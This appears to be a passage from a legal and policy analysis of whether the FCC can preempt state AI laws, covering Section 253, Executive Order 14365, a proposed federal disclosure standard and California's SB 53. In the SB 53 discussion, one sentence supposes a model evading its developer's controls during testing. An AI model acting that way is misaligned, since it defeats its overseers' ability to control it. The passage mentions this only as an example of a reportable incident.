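Section 332(c)(7) is narrower. It limits how state and local governments regulate the "placement, construction, and modification" of facilities for personal wireless services, such as cell towers. Governments must decide on applications within a reasonable time, may not unreasonably discriminate between companies offering equivalent services, and may not effectively prohibit wireless service. A company can sue if a government breaks these rules. The section would apply if a city refused to approve an antenna because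 the equipment used AI, but it is a poor fit for a law about how a company uses AI after the antenna is up.

### Testing two kinds of AI law

Suppose a state required a human engineer to approve every change that an AI system makes to a wireless network. Wireless companies can use these systems to shift capacity as traffic moves around a city, so waiting for approval could cause dropped calls. The law would directly affect a telecommunications service, and a company with data showing a serious loss of capacity would have a good argument that the law "materially inhibits" that service. The argument would be much weaker if ordinary software could do the job almost as well.

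The state could respond that human approval protects 911 calls from AI errors. To use the exception in Section 253(b), it would have to show that the requirement was necessary for public safety and applied evenly to competing companies. A rule covering every change might go further than necessary. The FCC could then preempt the rule for routine changes and leave it in place for those that affect emergency calls.

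A law about customer service would be easier to defend. If a state required phone companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI agent, the companies could still use the agent and sell the same phone service. Adding a sentence to a script or chat window costs little. Even if the FCC found a prohibitive effect, the state could argue that the disclosure was necessary to "safeguard the rights of consumers", which the exception expressly covers.

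If a state required all employers to test AI hiring software for bias, a phone company would have to test the software it uses to hire technicians. The testing might raise the company's costs a little, as payroll taxes and workplace safety laws do. If any added cost were enough for preemption under Section 253, almost every state law that applies to business would be at risk. A law on AI in lending would have even less to do with phone service, although it might affect a carrier that uses AI to decide which customers can buy a phone on credit.

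Even if the FCC won such a case, it could at most stop the state from enforcing the hiring law in ways that block telecommunications service, because Section 253 protects the ability to provide that service. Banks, hospitals and software companies would still have to obey the law, so the FCC could not use Section 253 to free AI developers from state regulation in general.

### The comments

Several industry groups urged the FCC to go ahead. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for competitive network companies, asked the FCC to confirm that Section 253 applies when state or local AI requirements materially inhibit network construction or operations, and to preempt state AI laws that effectively prohibit covered services. It also asked the FCC to apply the permit deadlines for other wireline facilities to "AI-enabling infrastructure", such as fiber huts and small computing sites near users.

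INCOMPAS argued in part that the same fiber carries both AI applications and telecommunications. This is a good argument about permits, since a city that delays a cable delays everything the cable will carry. It is a weaker argument about AI laws, because a state that regulates how chatbots talk to children does not stop anyone from laying fiber or connecting a call.

INCOMPAS also asked the FCC to seek specific examples of AI-related permitting barriers "to build a comprehensive record". This suggests that in November 2025 even a group that wanted the agency to act still considered the evidence thin.

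The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also called for preemption under Section 253 as part of a broader request to remove barriers to building networks. Another group, Connect AI, filed comments that both the attorneys general and the FCC later cited. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, industry commenters urged the FCC to read Section 253 as authorizing broad preemption of state AI requirements that could interfere with telecommunications.

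There is a more indirect argument for such a reading. ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable and broadband companies, told the FCC that whether a company builds a network often depends on broadband profits, so state regulation of broadband prices could leave residents without a phone network too. Someone could make the same argument about AI: strict state laws might reduce demand for AI services, which would reduce internet traffic and the return on new fiber. But each added step makes the harm to phone service harder to prove, and the argument could apply to any law that affects a business with heavy internet use.

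The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to this kind of reach on December 17, 2025. In their reply comments, posted by the California Attorney General, they pointed out that besides powering chatbots, AI recommends movies, ranks products in online stores and helps diagnose patients. They argued that states "across the political spectrum" have legitimate concerns about how businesses use AI. PYMNTS reports that they urged the FCC to abandon any declaratory ruling that would preempt state laws governing or limiting AI.

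This is a strong objection to a ruling that covers AI laws as a group. Because so many businesses use AI, such a ruling would turn a statute about phone competition into a general limit on state power, and nothing in Section 253 suggests that Congress intended that. The objection is weaker against a narrow decision on a law like the one requiring engineers to approve network changes, because the FCC would be judging that law's effect on phone service, as it does in other Section 253 cases.

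Attorneys general filed again on January 15, 2026, the day replies on the wireless notice were due. EPIC, the New York-based privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, and Free Press, which campaigns on media and internet policy, also filed against preemption.

### The 2026 wireline proposal

The FCC returned to the wireline docket on June 25, 2026, when all three commissioners approved a notice of proposed rulemaking. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) would presume that a state or local government violates Section 253 if it takes more than 120 days to decide on a wireline project's permits. Fees would have to roughly match the government's costs for the project, and free fiber or other benefits that a city demands would count towards those fees.

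In the new notice, the FCC did not repeat the AI question from paragraph 53, and it neither proposed nor asked anything else about state AI laws. Its summary of the 2025 inquiry covers delays, fees, demands for free benefits and the catch-all request for other state and local requirements, but does not mention AI. The term "AI" appears in the discussion only in the name of a commenter, Connect AI.

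The FCC did not explain the omission. It may have concluded that the comments did not show a problem, or it may have left AI out to avoid a fight over AI policy in a permitting rule. By then, Executive Order 14365 had also given the FCC a separate AI task. The omission does not mean the FCC decided that Section 253 doesn't preempt state AI laws.

The notice included some of what INCOMPAS wanted. The FCC asked whether the 120-day limit should cover facilities outside the public right-of-way, such as fiber huts. For lines that can carry phone service, it also proposed a presumption against longer reviews or higher fees based on the other services the lines will carry. Under that rule, a city could not take longer to review such a line on the grounds that it would also serve an AI data center. These proposals would help companies build networks for AI without affecting state laws on how people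 use AI.

Preemption of a particular AI law also remains possible. The FCC disclosed that it was evaluating complaints about "certain specific state and local government requirements" to decide whether to start preemption cases on its own initiative (FCC, 2026). It did not name the requirements, so it is unclear whether any concern AI.

The commissioners themselves would probably have to decide a petition against a state AI law, since it would certainly be novel. An earlier draft of the June notice would have let FCC staff decide new and novel preemption petitions, but the final version dropped this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) suggests that the change may reflect greater caution about preemption.

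The last comments on the wireline proposal were due on November 5, 2026. Adopting that proposal would not settle the AI questions in the wireless notice, which are in a separate docket.

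## The proposed federal disclosure standard for AI models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, while the FCC was still collecting comments on state AI laws and networks. The order gave the agency a task that extended beyond networks to AI models themselves, including those unconnected to any phone system.

### What the order requires

Section 6 of the order, a single sentence, requires the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether the agency should set a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override any state laws in conflict with it (Federal Register, 2025). The chair must start within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and must consult the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who at the time was the venture capitalist David Sacks.

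Trump's order requires the FCC to consider whether to adopt a standard, so the agency could comply by opening an inquiry and then deciding against one. The order also does not specify which models a standard would cover, what developers would disclose or who would receive their reports.

An executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted, and section 9 leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged. It also rules out lawsuits to enforce the order, so an AI company could not sue under the order to make Carr meet the deadline. Bullock (2025) stresses in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not preempt any state law by itself.

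Other agencies got related tasks. The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation identifying onerous state AI laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

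The Commerce evaluation must also identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An FCC disclosure standard would also force companies to speak, so a developer could challenge it with the same argument the administration makes against state laws. The standard would be easier to defend if it required only plain facts about a model, because courts are more tolerant of rules that require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product.

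### The reading that the order covers on-air labels

Some of the broadcasting press took the order to be about AI on the air. Media Confidential's *E-O Sparks Potential Clash Over Regulation of AI in Broadcasting* (2025) described a standard for "AI-generated content" that might override state laws requiring on-air disclaimers. Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* said the order could change how stations disclose AI in political ads, synthetic voices and deepfake audio. It also suggested that New York's new law requiring advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers now faced uncertainty.

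This is probably a misreading, because Section 6 refers to "AI models" and does not mention broadcasting, advertising or AI-generated content. A state law requiring developers to build a label into everything their models produce might fall under Section 6. But a law requiring advertisers to label their commercials regulates the commercials, regardless of which model the advertiser used.

The FCC could still ask about on-air labels, since it decides the scope of its own proceedings, and it would have firmer authority over stations than over AI developers. But Carr argued in 2024 that the FCC had no power to require such labels on political ads, so he would have to explain why it could now set a national standard for them.

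### The commissioners' positions

Carr immediately welcomed the order and announced on December 12 that the FCC would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). In a statement carried by the radio trade publication Talkers, he praised Trump for targeting "excessive state regulations" that would hold the country back and "insert ideological bias into AI models".

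Carr was more guarded five days later, when all three commissioners testified to the Senate. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked him whether Congress or the president and his agencies had the authority to preempt state AI laws. Carr replied that the FCC would initiate a proceeding, and added, "We are open minded on where that goes." Gomez told Klobuchar that the FCC had "very dubious authority" to preempt these laws. She said the Communications Act does not mention AI, and that without a comprehensive federal framework there was nothing for the FCC to preempt. The exchange is in the official hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

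Gomez's point about the missing framework applies to federal AI rules. State laws exist for the FCC to preempt, but there is no body of federal rules for them to conflict with, and the FCC would be trying to create one itself.

After the hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Carr in writing which part of the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state AI laws or set a standard for AI models. She asked four versions of the question, and Carr answered each with the same description of the executive order, without naming a statutory power. Cantwell also reminded him that he had said in 2024 that "Congress does not operate like a sieve" and that it must grant this kind of authority explicitly. Trusty told Cantwell that she was open-minded about both the FCC's authority and the merits of a standard.

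Past presidents usually asked agencies like the FCC to act rather than ordering them to. Carr testified that the FCC is not formally an independent agency, and he wrote afterwards that a president can fire any commissioner at any time. On that view, he has little reason to refuse the assignment. But the order does not control the other commissioners' votes, and adopting a standard would take two of the three votes.

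Another senator, John Hickenlooper, asked whether the FCC might withhold money from its own phone and internet subsidy program in states with disfavored AI laws. Carr answered that the FCC was not considering doing so.

### A deadline that has not started to run

The Commerce evaluation was due on March 11, 2026, 90 days after the order. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in late April that Commerce had not published it. The department had also missed its deadline for the broadband funding conditions, and the FTC had missed its deadline for a policy statement. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the coming weeks and months.

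AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* nevertheless gives March 11 as the publication date and lists laws that the evaluation supposedly named. Axios is the better source, since its reporters were asking the agencies about the missing documents more than a month after that date. The wiki may have listed the due date as the publication date.

No evaluation appears to have come out since, and the FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a survey of the federal efforts published on November 29, mentions neither. One article's omission is weak evidence, but the trade press would be very unlikely to overlook an official list of onerous laws, because it would put states' broadband money at risk.

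If Commerce had met its deadline, the FCC would have had until June 9, 2026. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order to ban* (2025) reported an earlier deadline because it counted the 90 days from the order itself. So far, the FCC has not missed its deadline. If Commerce published on the last day of 2026, the FCC would have until March 31, 2027.

Carr does not have to wait for the list, because the FCC can open an inquiry on its own initiative, as it did on permits in 2025. He has a practical reason to wait, though, since the list would identify the state laws that the administration wants a federal standard to displace.

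The order requires only a "proceeding", so the FCC could comply by opening a notice of inquiry, a step that comes before a proposed rule, although Radio Ink called the proceeding a rulemaking. The FCC took almost nine months to move from its 2025 wireline inquiry to a proposed rule, which it has not adopted yet. At the same pace, an inquiry into AI models that opened in March 2027 would produce a proposal around the end of that year.

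The delay affects the other agencies unevenly. Commerce cannot apply the funding penalty as written until it has identified the onerous laws, but the Justice Department can sue a state whether or not its law is on the list. The department set up its task force in January, according to a memo it gave S&P Global Market Intelligence.

### Whether the FCC has authority over AI developers

The Communications Act applies to interstate "communication by wire or radio", which it defines broadly enough to include services incidental to the transmission of writing, pictures and sound. When someone in Ohio asks a chatbot a question, the question and answer travel by wire or radio to and from a distant data center. The FCC could therefore argue that it has jurisdiction over the developer.

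But almost every business sends data over a network, so this argument would also cover banks and online shops. The courts have not gone that far. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down an FCC rule that required makers of television receivers to build in an anti-piracy device. The court did so because the rule governed what the receiver did after the broadcast had arrived. A rule on how a developer trains and tests a model would have the same defect, since most of that work happens before any customer sends a message.

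Even a company that takes part in communication by wire may be largely free of FCC regulation, because the act separates telecommunications services from information services. The FCC can regulate a telecommunications provider's prices and practices but has little direct power over an information service. A chatbot closely fits the act's definition of an information service, which is the offering of a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications.

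In January 2025, another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, weakened the FCC's position by striking down the Biden-era net neutrality rules, which would have stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. The FCC had based those rules on a finding that internet access is a telecommunications service, but the court held that it is an information service. An AI developer is less likely to count as a telecommunications provider than the company that runs the wires to a customer's home.

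Carr could reply that he does not want to regulate AI heavily and that a short federal standard would mainly displace longer state ones. But a similar FCC effort on net neutrality during Trump's first term failed in court. The Commission classified internet access as an information service, repealed its own net neutrality rules, and barred states from adopting replacements. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt states in an area it has no power to regulate. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

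*Mozilla* does not fully settle the AI question. In that case the FCC had no federal rule to replace the state ones, whereas here it would have a disclosure standard. The court also left open the possibility that a particular state law could conflict with federal policy. But the FCC would first need authority to adopt the standard, and nothing in *Mozilla* supports that authority. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that treating broadband as an information service further weakens the case for preemption.

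Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether the act covers AI developers. Bullock adds that under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over an issue of great economic and political importance. Congress has not given that permission. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given the FCC power to preempt state AI laws, though it does not show that senators oppose every kind of preemption.

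Some lawyers have looked to section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tells the FCC to encourage the spread of advanced networks by removing "barriers to infrastructure investment". Lawyers have argued for decades over whether this section grants any power. Spiwak notes in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* that it never mentions preemption. He also recounts the FCC's failed attempt to use it against state laws that restricted city-owned broadband. That comparison is imperfect because those laws concerned a state's control over its own cities, which courts take special care to protect. A state that regulates a private AI company cannot claim that protection. Still, requiring a developer to publish safety information would hardly hinder investment in network infrastructure.

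Spiwak wants the federal government to override state AI laws, but he considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC can do so under the current act. His conclusion is more credible because it goes against his policy preference. He also warns that stretching the act could greatly expand the agency's powers. If Carr's FCC established that it could require a two-page disclosure from AI developers, a later chair could use the same authority to require a much longer one.

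### The best case for the FCC

The FCC has some implied power beyond its specific tasks. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), the Supreme Court let it regulate cable television, which the Communications Act did not then mention. Cable was communication by wire, and the FCC needed some control over it to carry out its duties regulating broadcast television.

The agency could make a similar argument about AI. Phone companies use models to manage traffic and detect illegal calls, and a faulty model could disrupt emergency calls. The FCC might say it cannot protect the phone network without knowing how those models work and when they fail. *Loper Bright* leaves some room for this argument because judges must still respect discretion that Congress has given an agency. The act gives the FCC such discretion by letting it make rules necessary to carry out its functions.

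This is a respectable argument for a standard that covers AI in phone networks, but it doesn't extend easily to a general-purpose model. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit required the FCC to tie its implied power to a specific duty in the statute and said broad statements of policy were not enough. The Communications Act contains no duty concerning whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

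The FCC would have stronger legal authority over AI phone calls. The TCPA directs it to set standards for systems that send artificial or prerecorded voice messages by telephone, including a requirement that each message identify the caller. The TCPA generally lets states impose stricter rules on in-state robocalls, but it makes an exception for these standards. The FCC could try to require these systems to disclose their use of AI as well, then argue that this requirement overrides conflicting state rules. Such a standard would resemble the robocall disclosure that the Commission proposed in 2024 and would leave most state laws on AI models in place.

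### California's SB 53 as a test

The most likely targets of a federal disclosure standard are state laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. A leaked draft of Trump's order criticized California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by name, but the final version did not. Bullock took this as a sign that SB 53 was a slightly less likely target, though still a probable one.

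SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks. If a developer asked the FCC to override that requirement, Section 253 would not apply, because publishing a document does not stop anyone from offering phone service. The FCC's powers to demand information from phone companies and broadcasters would not apply either, since the developer is neither. The remaining option is the implied power from *Southwestern Cable*, but the FCC would have to explain which of its duties a safety framework obstructs, and it is difficult to think of one.

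The FCC would also have to show that its standard conflicted with California's requirement. If the FCC required a one-page summary, a developer could easily comply with both by publishing the summary for the FCC and the full framework for California. To override California's requirement, the FCC would have to establish that its standard was a maximum and that Congress had authorized it to set one.

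The law's other main duty, reporting serious safety incidents to the state, is closer to the FCC's usual work. The FCC already makes phone companies report major network outages. If an AI system brought down a 911 network, the FCC could demand a report from the phone company and would have a plausible argument for asking about the model. But California's request for a report on the same failure would not prevent the FCC from getting its own. The FCC might object if the state made sensitive details about the network public, and it could try to preempt that part of the law. If a model evaded its developer's controls during testing, the incident would have no link to the phone network.

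The FCC could therefore override at most a small part of SB 53's reporting duty, and only in unusual cases. It appears to have no power to override the duty to publish a framework.

### The other federal routes

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Because the framework only makes recommendations, it gave the FCC no new authority. The order had barred the framework's drafters from proposing to preempt child safety laws and certain other laws, but that limit does not apply to the FCC's proceeding.

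The FTC has got further than the FCC. On July 1 it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take care that their AI systems did not discriminate unlawfully, and Trump had accused it in his order of forcing models to produce false results. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that developers could face legal risk if they changed a model's outputs to comply with a state law without clearly disclosing the change.

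EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. As Bullock had noted, a policy statement generally cannot do so by itself, although companies could cite it in court. He also doubted that the Colorado law required any deception, and pointed out that a company could avoid deceiving customers by telling them what it had done. Colorado had already replaced the law when the FTC voted. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower version based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

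Congress could settle the question of authority. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas include much of what an FCC standard would cover. The bill would preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally, protect minors, or govern the companies and people who use AI. If "new" means adopted after the bill becomes law, SB 53 might remain in force unchanged.

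The preemption clause is still in dispute. In a summary published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That version may have better prospects when Democrats take over the House in January. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow nationwide. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a provision that would preempt state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" at a December 1 panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

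A federal floor could still lead to disputes over whether a state law was more protective. For example, the federal law might give developers ten days to report a safety incident, while a state gave them fifteen but covered more kinds of incident. A court or a federal agency would then have to decide whether the state law counted as more protective overall.
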